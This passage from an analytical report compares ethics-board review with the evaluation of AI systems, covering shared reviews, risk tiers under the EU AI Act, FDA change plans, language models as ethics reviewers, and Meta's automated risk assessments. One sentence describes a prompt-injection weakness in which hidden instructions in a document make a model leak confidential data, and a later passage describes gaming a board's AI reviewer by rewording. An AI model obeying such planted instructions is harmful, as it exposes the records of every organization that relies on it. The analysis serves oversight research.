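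Whether many boards protect people better than one depends on how often each board misses a problem, whether they miss the same problems, and whether they tell each other what they find. Suppose a study at twelve hospitals has a dangerous flaw. Each hospital's board has a 25% chance of missing it, and the boards don't communicate. On average, three hospitals will go ahead with the study. If a single board with a 15% chance of missing the flaw decides for all twelve instead, the average falls to 1.8 hospitals, but whenever that board misses the flaw, all twelve go ahead.

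| Who reviews the study | Hospitals exposed on average | Chance that at least one is exposed | Chance that all twelve are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve boards, each missing 25% | 3 | 97% | About 1 in 17 million |
| One board, missing 15% | 1.8 | 15% | 15% |
| Two boards, each missing 15%, either of which can stop the study | 0.27 | 2% | 2% |

These figures assume that the boards' mistakes are independent, which is too optimistic. Boards read the same protocol and depend on the same applicant for information, so if one misses a flaw, others are likely to miss it too. If the twelve boards always missed the same flaws, all twelve hospitals would be exposed 25% of the time, and the single board would be better in every respect. The real chance of all twelve being exposed is somewhere between one in 17 million and 25%, but nobody has measured it. The 15% is also an assumption, because nobody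 has shown that single boards miss fewer flaws than local ones.

If twelve boards review a study independently, at least one will almost certainly notice the flaw, but that protects only its own hospital unless it warns the others. Two good boards that could each stop the study everywhere would do much better than twelve working separately, with a sixth of the reviews. But they would also stop more studies that are harmless.

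### One evaluation of an AI model for many users

Organizations that use a frontier model depend heavily on tests run by others, usually the developer. Few hospitals could test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, and it would make little sense for each to try. But user organizations typically have no equivalent of a reliance agreement that makes the evaluator responsible for certain questions and the user responsible for the rest.

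Such an agreement would name the exact model version and safeguards the evaluator tested. It would state which uses and languages the tests covered, and who must investigate if something goes wrong. The user would promise to keep to those conditions and report failures. Without these terms, a hospital and an evaluator might each assume that the other was responsible for checking how the model handles patient records.

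An error in a shared review of an AI model can spread further than one in the review of a twelve-hospital trial. Suppose an evaluator fails to notice that a model will reveal confidential data when a document contains hidden instructions to do so. Every organization that connects the model to its records then has the same weakness, and an attacker who finds it can use it against any of them.

A second evaluation adds little work per user when many users share it. Using the earlier guess of 2,700 hours per model, two full evaluations would take 5,400 hours, or 5.4 hours per user if 1,000 users shared them. If every user instead did its own three-day check, the total would be 24,000 hours, and few of those checks would be good enough to find a subtle danger. The two evaluators should use different tests, however, so that a mistake in one test doesn't mislead both.

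Hospitals could also pool their results from testing a tool on patients. Suppose twelve hospitals test a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each has 40 patients who develop it. If the system catches 32 of the 40 cases (80%) at one hospital, its true detection rate there could be anywhere from 65% to 90%. If it catches 80% of the 480 cases across all twelve, the range narrows to between 76% and 83%.

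But the pooled figure can hide a hospital where the system works badly. If the system catches 80% of sepsis cases at eleven hospitals and 50% at the twelfth, the overall rate is still 77.5%. The twelfth hospital might adopt the system because of that figure and miss half its cases. Its own 40 patients would reveal the problem, since catching 20 of 40 cases implies a true rate of at most about 65%. Hospitals should publish results for each site as well as the total.

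### Accepting another country's tests

Governments could rely on each other's evaluations in the same way, but they need access to the model or good evidence from those who have tested it. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked that US agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does, which would have made the two countries test one after the other.

If two governments each need 30 days to test a model, testing one after the other takes 60 days, while testing at the same time takes 30. A company that wants to release its model after 30 days would be tempted to leave out the second government. If the second government could rely on the first one's results, it could spend its remaining time on questions the first left open.

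That would be hard at present, because the US government publishes so little about its tests of particular models. British officials may see more in private than the public does. If they don't, they would be accepting an American conclusion without knowing which tests the center ran or how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities.

The joint exercise by government institutes suggests that countries would need to exchange more than scores, because results changed with the number of attempts and with who graded the transcripts. A country relying on another's review needs the transcripts, the settings and the exact model version, and it should rerun a small sample. It can then apply its own threshold for acceptable risk. This would resemble IRBshare, in which boards shared their reviews but still made their own decisions.

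### What each user still has to check

The Trial Innovation Network's boards learned that local facts can change the main ethical judgment. Several of their studies compared a new treatment with usual care, which differed between hospitals, so the balance of risks and benefits differed too. The boards often found this out by chance while talking to site staff. They began sending each site questions written for the particular study.

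An AI evaluator could likewise give every user a short list of questions that the shared tests can't answer. For a hospital, the division might look like this.

| Question | What the shared evaluation can supply | What the hospital must check |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same system? | Results for a named version and its safeguards | The version, settings and connected tools it has installed |
| Is it accurate? | Results from many hospitals, listed separately | Results for its own patients, including groups that might fare worse |
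| Does it work in the right languages? | Results for each language tested | The languages its patients and staff use |
| Is it better than current practice? | A comparison with a stated alternative | What its own staff do now |
| Can anyone act on the output? | How often the system raises an alert | How many alerts its staff can handle |
| Is the use allowed? | An analysis of national law | State law, contracts and any consent patients have given |

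The local check on patient groups might have caught the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. A hospital without the staff for this check could get help with the analysis from a larger hospital, but it would still have to use data from its own patients.

Hospitals shouldn't repeat the whole evaluation. If a hospital spends its few available hours rerunning hacking tests, it will probably learn nothing the evaluator didn't already know, and it will have less time to find out whether its nurses can respond to the alerts.

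Any hospital that discovers a failure must also tell the evaluator, who must quickly warn the other hospitals. The agreement should set a deadline in hours or days. Ethics boards are supposed to receive prompt reports of unexpected problems in a study, but according to Green and colleagues, "prompt" can mean 24 hours at one institution and ten days at another.

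## Which systems and updates can safely get lighter review?

Sharing one review saves work when many hospitals use the same system, but it does little for an organization with a thousand different systems. Such an organization usually sorts them into risk tiers based on the harm they could do, and each tier gets a set depth of review.

Suppose a full review takes 24 hours and a light one takes two (both guesses). Fully reviewing 1,000 AI uses would take 24,000 hours. If only 50 of them need it, giving the rest a light review cuts the total by 87%, to 3,100 hours. But someone has to pick out those 50, often in a few minutes and from a short description. A dangerous use sent to light review gets two hours from a reviewer who expects it to be harmless, so much of the risk depends on the sorting.

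### How ethics boards sort studies

American boards use the minimal-risk test and a federal list of procedures, such as taking blood by finger stick, to decide which studies get expedited review. A reviewer who thinks a listed study is riskier than it looks can still send it to the full board, according to Kennesaw State University's *Types of IRB Review*. Exempt research has its own list of categories.

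The revised Common Rule, which most institutions had to follow from January 2019, expanded the lighter tiers of review. It exempted more research on existing medical records and added an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", such as having adults solve puzzles in a noisy room after they agree to take part. A study on the list for expedited review now counts as minimal risk unless the reviewer decides otherwise and records why, so a reviewer in a hurry will tend to leave it in the lighter tier.

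In Britain, review by a sub-committee is called proportionate review. Questionnaires on non-sensitive topics can qualify, and the sub-committee can refer a difficult study to a full meeting.

Researchers often make the first guess about which tier of review their project needs. At the University of Mary Washington, those who think their project is exempt apply for an exemption, and the board's chair or a deputy checks whether it qualifies (*IRB Review Process*). At CSU Bakersfield, a staff coordinator handles exempt studies and two experienced members read expedited ones, usually within two to three weeks (*3 Levels of IRB Review*). If those two members each spend as long as a British committee member does, an expedited review takes about five hours of members' time, compared with 16 to 19 for a full committee.

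Institutions don't always save that time. *An assessment of the human subjects protection review process for exempt research*, by Loe, Winkelman and Robertson, reports that many put exempt research through the same process as everything else. This takes up the time of the people who also review the risky studies, though a cautious office may see it as the safe choice.

Boards also disagree about which tier a study belongs in. Elaine Larson's research group planned to study how the working conditions of intensive care nurses affect safety by surveying nurses and combining their answers with hospital records and past patient data. *A survey of IRB process in 68 U.S. hospitals*, by Larson, Bratts and colleagues, records how each hospital handled this one study.

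| Level of review | Hospitals | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 14 | 11 days |
| Expedited | 42 | 55 days |
| Full board | 12 | 47 days |

Two hospitals picked at random would have chosen different levels of review 55% of the time. Larson's group thought that expedited review was correct under the federal criteria, so by that standard 14 hospitals chose too little review and 12 chose too much. The survey dates from 2004, before the revision of the Common Rule, but boards have disagreed about other studies too. *Navigating the institutional review board approval process* reports that hospitals ranged from exempt to full review for an observational study of critical illness. The 31 boards that considered one genetic study split between expedited and full review.

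Expedited review was also the slowest of the three. Its median was 30 days, compared with 25 for full review, so the difference was not only due to a few extreme delays, such as the 303 days one hospital took. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* quotes two possible reasons from Marjorie Speers, who then ran the organization that accredits boards. A hospital may have only a couple of people who do expedited reviews, and someone deciding alone may be less confident than the same person on a full board. A light tier therefore needs its own staff, and rules clear enough that one person is willing to approve a system or update.

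### Who sorts AI systems

The European Union's AI Act has four tiers: it bans some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires others (such as chatbots) to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and places few requirements on the rest. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. It can also be high-risk because its use is on a list covering sensitive areas, including hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

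A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk tier. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four exceptions: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, and preparing for an assessment someone else will make. None applies if the system profiles people. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) decides whether an exception applies, which the law firm Freshfields describes as self-declaring that the system is not high-risk.

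Some of these exceptions depend on how people use the system after it is sold. Software that summarizes job applications for a recruiter might count as preparation. But if the recruiter has 400 applications and reads only the summaries, the software strongly influences who gets an interview, whatever the provider intended.

The provider must write down its reasons for exempting a system before selling it, and national authorities can ask to see them. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop this registration, but Parliament and the member states kept a simplified version, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They were right, because without a list of exempted systems, nobody could draw a sample to check.

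Even in the high-risk tier, most providers of systems on the sensitive list assess their own systems. Only biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces or emotions, may need review by an outside body. According to The Art of Service, a compliance vendor, they need it if the provider hasn't fully applied the official technical standards or if no such standards exist. A company that sells hiring software can therefore decide which tier the software belongs in and carry out the required review itself.

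These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive list, but the standards weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for that list and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also narrowed the second group. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient now counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger people.

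In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidance with examples, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use it as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

American federal agencies sort their own uses of AI under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume are high-impact, but officials can decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition. For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and give affected people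 a way to appeal.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular use. The officer must state in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and reconsider the waiver every year. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using any system that didn't meet them. They report on their own compliance, mainly through the yearly inventory of AI uses.

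Developers of frontier models sort them by capability. They set thresholds, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and promise stronger safeguards for a model that crosses one. The developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold, sometimes with outside advice. This kind of sorting saves less work than the others. An ethics board can place a study in a tier by reading a few pages, but a developer has to test a model to learn how dangerous it is, and that testing is most of the review.

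| Scheme | What puts a system in the top tier | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A sensitive use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Usually the provider | A database entry; authorities can request the reasoning |
| M-25-21 | A significant effect on rights or safety | The agency that uses the system | The inventory and summaries of waivers |
| Frontier developers' policies | A dangerous capability | The developer | Whatever the developer publishes |

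In all three schemes, the organization that wants to use or sell the system chooses its review tier. Researchers also propose a tier for their own studies, but someone from the board's office usually checks their choice before the study begins.

### How reliably people sort AI uses

In 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, a German organization classified 106 AI systems under it and found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear (appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023); sample size from the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024)). The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were resolved. The final law has different criteria, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

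The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a much larger study, used the final text. Researchers collected 2,451 AI uses from the websites of 628 German startups and gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use. They couldn't classify 69 startups (11%). Of the other 559, a quarter were high-risk, 26% had to meet transparency requirements and 48% were low-risk.

The institute's study doesn't show that the European Commission was wrong in 2021 when it predicted that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The institute concluded that high-risk AI is much more common than that, but it counted startups, which had about four uses each, rather than applications. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about a quarter of startups would have at least one high-risk use. The true share of uses is probably higher than 7%, because a startup's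 products tend to be similar. The researchers also ignored the four exceptions, which would move some startups out of the high-risk tier.

The study is more useful for showing why sorting is difficult. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair may be low-risk in an ordinary factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, because the turbine is critical infrastructure. A program that plans shifts may be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, but can easily become high-risk if it uses information about individual employees. A website often doesn't include such details, and a provider that sells the same product to many kinds of customers may not know them either.

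Five language models did the first sorting by majority vote, and two people then checked every label. The software had correctly marked all 142 startups that the reviewers considered high-risk. It had also marked 49 of the 270 low-risk startups as high-risk. These are the right kind of mistakes for a sorter to make, since a false alarm costs some hours of review and a miss can let a dangerous system through. (The designers broke ties in favor of the lower tier, which is hard to justify in a tool meant to catch dangerous uses.)

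However, the reviewers saw the software's label and its reasons before they decided. People often accept a plausible answer they are shown, so both the software and the reviewers may have missed some high-risk startups. A better test would have two people sort the same uses without seeing the software's answers or each other's.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied the people who will often have to do the sorting, including engineers and product managers, at a company with more than 100,000 employees. They built a web tool that turns the AI Act into a series of questions, watched 11 people use it on their own projects, and then had 67 more use it alone.

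Many of the 11 struggled with terms such as "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's law on machinery defined differently. Some misclassified their systems because they answered a question about banned practices based on how someone might misuse the system, rather than on its intended purpose. Only half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool without help.

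Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether one of 20 other EU laws requires an outside assessment of the product. Answering it requires knowing the scope and procedures of each law, and few engineers know these. Yet only six of the 67 clicked to see an expert's contact details. People who don't realize they have misunderstood a question have no reason to ask for help, so an organization shouldn't rely on staff to notice which cases are hard.

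Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence, but not whether the final answers were right or whether two people would classify the same system the same way. There is therefore still no equivalent of Larson's survey for sorting AI systems.

### What a random re-check finds

An organization can test its sorting by giving a random sample of the light tier a full review. In the earlier example of 1,000 uses, if the sorter misses 10% of the 50 that are truly high-risk, the light tier will contain five high-risk uses and 950 others. A 5% sample of that tier would be 48 uses.

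The re-check finds an average of 0.25 missed uses. It has a 77% chance of finding none, even if the reviewers recognize every high-risk use they see. With 1,000 new uses every year, the organization would take more than four years on average to find its first missed use.

Finding no high-risk uses among the 48 would also be weak evidence that the sorter works. At the 95% confidence level, the light tier could still contain as many as 56, which is more than the total in the example. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, reviewers would have to re-check about 45% of the tier, which would undo much of the saving.

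The same problem affects inspections of ethics boards. HHS's oversight office aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, according to GAO. If one in 20 organizations had a serious problem and the office chose which to inspect at random, it would find none of them in most years.

Making the sorter more cautious usually takes fewer review hours per dangerous use caught than a random re-check. The German software sent 18% of low-risk startups to the high-risk tier. At that rate, 171 of the 950 harmless uses would get an unnecessary full review, each taking 22 hours more than a light one. If this caution eliminated all five misses, it would add about 750 hours for each dangerous use caught, compared with about 4,200 for the random re-check. The cautious version would take about 6,900 hours in total, compared with 24,000 for reviewing everything fully.

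Reviewers can also focus their re-checks on the areas where they expect the most misses. Suppose 200 of the uses in the light tier are in areas such as hiring or health, and four of the five misses are among them. Forty re-checks in that group would find 0.8 misses on average, over three times as many as 48 spread across the whole tier. The remaining eight can stay random, because the organization may be wrong about where its mistakes are.

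Random re-checks are better for measuring how often the sorter makes mistakes than for catching individual cases, and they work best for this when organizations pool their results. If twenty agencies each re-checked 48 uses, they would find about five misses in total, enough to begin to see a pattern. Even one miss should prompt a wider check. For example, if a benefits tool got into the light tier because its description called it "decision support", reviewers should immediately re-examine every use with a similar description.

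### Deciding in advance which updates are safe

A system placed in the correct review tier may no longer belong there after its developer changes it. If reviewers approved every change in advance, as ethics boards do, a hospital tool retrained every month would need twelve approvals a year.

The FDA lets medical device makers get approval for a set of future changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit power to do this in 2022, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together.

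Suppose a company makes software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The first part of its plan lists the changes the company expects to make, such as retraining the software on more scans and adapting it to two new models of scanner. The second part describes how the company will make and test each change: where the new scans will come from, how it will keep training scans separate from test scans, what score the new version must reach, and how it will tell hospitals about the update. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

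After authorization, the company can retrain the software, run the promised tests and release the new version without asking the FDA again. If the new version fails a test, the company can't release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules. For example, a version that also looked for brain tumors would need a new application because that is a different intended use.

The plan can let performance decline gradually if it compares each update only with the previous version. Suppose the software detects 90% of strokes, and the plan allows each update to be up to one percentage point worse than the last. Ten updates could then lower detection to 80% without breaking the plan. Comparing every update with the original version prevents this.

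A company can also get an inadequate version through a test by trying repeatedly. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one passes. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require fresh test scans for each one.

The EU has a similar rule. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but if the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in its first assessment don't count as substantial, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Most providers of systems on the sensitive list do that first assessment themselves, so often nobody outside the company has approved the permitted changes. By contrast, the FDA's reviewers can reject a plan that is too vague.

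Rules triggered by changes can also discourage improvements. High-risk systems already on the EU market when the new requirements start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The provider of an old hiring tool might delay correcting a bias if the correction would bring the whole tool under the law. An exception for narrow safety fixes, like the one ethics boards make for immediate danger, would reduce this problem. Companies using it would have to report the fix to the authorities afterwards.

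A plan made in advance works well for a system with one purpose and a test that has known right answers. It works much less well for a new frontier model, because the developer can't list in advance everything the model will be able to do. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy took another approach. It required a full assessment of a new model if quick tests suggested an advance equal to a fourfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods), or if six months of other improvements had built up. The time limit was a useful backup because several small updates could each stay below the threshold but add up to a large change.

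A hospital may not know when a tool has been updated. If a vendor replaces the general model inside a tool that summarizes patient records, the tool may look the same but make new kinds of mistakes. The contract should require the vendor to announce the change, and the hospital should treat the updated tool as a new system unless the vendor can show that the earlier test results still apply.

Systems can also become less accurate even when nobody changes them. A hospital might start testing more patients for infection, which could give its sepsis warning tool a different mix of cases from those in the original evaluation. Rules that require review after a modification would not apply, but a yearly review could catch the problem, and continuous monitoring could catch it sooner. A light-tier system therefore needs a date for its next review as well as a list of changes that would trigger an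 earlier one.

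## How much of the reviewing can software do?

Yearly re-reviews and random re-checks take time even in a light tier, so organizations are turning to software. A review involves checking that an application is complete, finding similar past cases, running tests, grading the results, flagging risks, and deciding. Software already does some of these tasks well, but there is hardly any evidence on how well it decides.

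### Checking forms and finding past cases

Software is well suited to checking completeness, because a required item is either there or missing. Supporters hope that automating these checks will leave reviewers more time for difficult ethical questions (Zhao, 2025, *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*).

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used OpenAI and Google models to check animal research proposals for common errors before experts read them. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, at least 80% of the errors the models flagged were real. This figure, called precision, doesn't count the errors the models missed, so a program that flagged one obvious error per proposal and missed the rest could score 100%. The models also had trouble with tables, including those that classify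 how much pain a procedure causes.

*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the main facts in Japanese trial documents. GPT-4o extracted the study design and the participants' risks and benefits correctly in all ten attempts, and the study's aims and background in eight. The older GPT-4 got the aims and background fully right only three times. One mistake was shortening "trastuzumab BS", a biosimilar (close copy) of a biological drug, to the name of the original drug.

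GPT-4o listed anywhere from three to eight benefits for participants when given ordinary instructions, but the same two every time when given detailed ones. Its consistency therefore came largely from the people who wrote the instructions. Both models are now badly out of date, and current ones would probably extract the facts more reliably.

A rubric can also miss problems that its writers didn't foresee, and better models may not fix that. The organizers of BOSC, a conference on open-source software in biology, had AI compare submissions with a written rubric before people reviewed them. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) reports that this worked well on the whole, but that the AI tended to differ from human reviewers in cases the rubric's writers hadn't foreseen, such as one about licensing. An AI safety rubric written in spring won't cover a danger that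 somebody discovers in autumn, so a tool that follows the rubric faithfully can quickly produce checklist drift.

Software could also search a board's past decisions. In the interview *Chat-IRB*, one of the people who proposed training a model for a particular board describes uses from summaries and early screening to more substantial work. Such a model might help boards that forget their own precedents. Vepřek, Seymour and Michelucci (2020), in *Human computation requires and enables a new approach to ethical review*, wanted a repository of approved protocols, so that reviewers would consider only the parts of a new project that differ from an approved one.

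Both were untested proposals, and small differences between projects can matter a great deal. Suppose a board has approved a survey about drug use, and another researcher wants to use it in a prison. Only the line about recruitment is new, but prisoners may fear the guards will see their answers, which changes the risk of every question.

### Language models as ethics reviewers

In a test published in 2024 in the *Journal of Empirical Research on Human Research Ethics*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard ten scenarios from the work of ethics boards. The platforms effectively identified conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants, according to ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI*. But Hosseini and colleagues point out that the researchers didn't evaluate the quality of the answers, so the test gives no error rate. None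 of the platforms could consistently handle quorum rules, and their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent.

The models sometimes missed crucial issues until someone asked a more specific question, such as how to design the consent form. This offers limited reassurance, because a reviewer who can ask the right question has already noticed where the problem might be.

Grohmann (2025), in *EthicAlly*, tested a prototype that uses Claude Sonnet 4 to advise social scientists before they apply to an ethics board. Another AI model wrote 25 fictional proposals, each with an ethical problem that Grohmann had specified. EthicAlly named that problem in 24 of the 25. The exception was a plan to offer homeless people incentives to join the labor market. Grohmann saw this as an attempt to make them conform, but acknowledged that many human reviewers would also have considered it harmless.

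Given a score of 24 out of 25, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. The rate might be lower for real applications. In one test proposal, a surgeon planned to interview patients on the surgeon's own ward, and the proposal plainly stated that the interviewer was also the ward's lead consultant. A real applicant might leave that out. Every test proposal had a planted problem, so the test can't show how often EthicAlly would raise a serious objection to a sound study.

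For *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025), two ethicists reviewed a real proposal to collect videos about children and beauty products from YouTube and TikTok. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times. The table shows how many reviews raised each of several issues.

| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5) | Claude (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
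| Whether researchers can skip informed consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in choosing whom to study | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Whether this is human-subjects research at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ethicists raised 12 issues between them but had only three in common, and all ten AI reviews included those three. So the models were good at finding the problems that experts agree on. They were less reliable at judging whether the study involved human subjects in the legal sense, which can determine whether it needs a board's review.

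Both models raised an average of 7.6 issues per review. Hey and colleagues suspect that this number reflects the usual length of a model's answer more than the proposal. If so, a harmless study would also get seven or eight objections, and someone would have to work out that none of them mattered. The researchers' board had approved this proposal as exempt after its staff checked the precautions.

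None of these studies compared a model's verdicts with the decisions of real boards across many protocols, and nobody appears to have done so with a current model. The HRA could do it fairly easily because it already has the committees' minutes from its shared exercises. Researchers could check whether a model raises the concerns that most committees raised, and whether its other concerns are real ones that the committees missed.

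### Running and grading tests of AI models

Software does much more of the reviewing when the subject is an AI model. A program can give a model hundreds of hacking puzzles, ten times each, and check whether its answers are right. The program will also repeat its designers' mistakes, as happened with the misnamed file in the governments' joint exercise. People still have to choose the tests and look into strange results.

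Grading is harder when the output is a conversation or a long series of actions. AI graders often disagreed with people in the joint exercise, but a newer model did better on a different task. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge from chat records whether online workers had used AI to answer surveys. On 100 submissions that people had also labeled, the kappa for agreement between the model and people was 0.76.

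That is good agreement, but it can hide mistakes about rare events. If the people and the model had each marked ten of the 100 submissions, a kappa of 0.76 would mean they agreed on about eight of the ten. They would agree on 96% of all submissions, yet the model would have missed a fifth of the ones people marked, and an evaluator looking for rare misbehavior cares mostly about those.

AI graders may also rank work correctly but score it too high. In *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*, people and AI graders agreed on which models had written the most and least comprehensive proposals. People rated ChatGPT-o1 the most accurate, while the AI graders placed DeepSeek R1 alongside it at the top. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two models, but deciding whether a model is safe enough to approve requires accurate scores. *From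 Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes a way to calibrate AI graders' scores against human ratings.

Evaluators can also correct for a grader's mistakes by having people check a sample. Suppose an AI grader marks 200 of 10,000 transcripts as harmful. People read all 200 and confirm 150. They also read a random 500 of the other 9,800 and find five harmful ones, which suggests the grader missed about 98 in all. The best estimate of the total is then 248 harmful transcripts, and people have read only 700. The estimate is still rough, because finding five in 500 is compatible with anywhere from about 30 to 230 missed transcripts.

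### Automated decisions at Meta

For years, Meta's staff assessed the risks of new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and had to approve each one before it reached users. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. They had obtained internal documents describing the new process.

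A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has done these things. The team also decides whether to ask for a human review, for example if the project involves new risks.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Yet the documents showed that it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since moving a button in a teenager's account is a low-risk change in a sensitive area. But somebody has to tell such changes apart from dangerous ones, and Meta partly judges its product teams on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger,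 a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". (Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.)

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization because technology could now handle routine work, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* says more than 100 people were reportedly losing their jobs, and that an internal memo described a move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to "a more consistent and automated process".

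The new process is probably more consistent, but a board that approves everything would be too. To judge the process, outsiders would need to know how often experienced reviewers would have overturned an instant decision. Meta's audits could supply that figure, but Meta didn't include one in its reply to NPR. The job cuts may also have left fewer people to do the audits.

### What a human signature adds

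A common safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, as Canada requires for its two highest levels of risk. Hosseini and colleagues also want people to decide, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee quality. They mention a paper that editors and peer reviewers let through even though it contained an AI-generated picture of a rat with bizarre genitals. The journal later retracted the paper.

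People may do worse when the software gives them bad advice, a problem called automation bias. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, 30 pharmacists checked medications with and without AI help. Half got advice from a "black box" program, and the other half also saw how uncertain the program was. The black box slowed pharmacists down, and its bad advice made them less accurate. Seeing the uncertainty helped pharmacists decide faster and protected them against advice to approve the wrong medication.

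The experiment had only thirty participants, although each made about 170 decisions. It suggests that a better display can reduce automation bias. Ethics reviewers and AI evaluators may be more vulnerable to this bias than pharmacists, who can compare the pills with the prescription. Ethics reviewers have no such reference for judging whether a study's risks are reasonable.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. A required signature may then make things worse, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame from the officials who chose it to the employee who signs. Green wants agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the decision and that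 people can oversee it.

An agency could test this by occasionally giving its reviewers a wrong recommendation and counting how often they overrule it. Asking them whether the software influences them is much less useful, because people often don't notice what has influenced them. At the AI conference AAAI-26, reviewers could read an AI review beside the human ones, and most said it hadn't changed their evaluation, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). If these reviewers were right, the AI reviews had little effect on most decisions, even though survey respondents rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures of quality.

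### When every review comes from one model

A single model tends to make the same omissions each time. Claude's reviews never mentioned bias in choosing whom to study, so a board that ran it five times might have taken the matching reports as confirmation that there was no such bias. GPT-4o's reviews mentioned it every time, so adding one of them would have been more useful than running Claude four more times.

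But different models also share mistakes. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* compares three models on 233 exam questions. GPT-5.1 got five wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 eight, and Gemini 3 Pro nine. The study concludes that their error patterns differ considerably, but its p-values (0.375 for GPT-5.1 against Claude and 0.219 against Gemini) are possible only if GPT-5.1 shared four of its five mistakes with each. If the models had made mistakes independently, GPT-5.1 would have shared about 0.2 mistakes with each on average.

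All three models must therefore have gotten at least three of the same questions wrong. Some of those questions may have been ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key, and a genetics exam is very different from an ethics review. Still, agreement among three models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers.

Applicants use these models too. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, the chair of one board says its members believe applicants wrote some protocols partly with AI tools. A model that leaves a risk out of a protocol may also overlook it when reviewing that protocol for the board. An applicant can run a draft through the board's model repeatedly and change the wording until the objections stop, without making the study safer.

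### Three ways to combine people and software

Suppose a board gets 1,000 applications, 50 of which have a serious flaw. People reading alone miss 20% of the flaws. The software misses 10% but also flags 15% of the sound applications. All these figures are guesses. The board could use the software in three ways.

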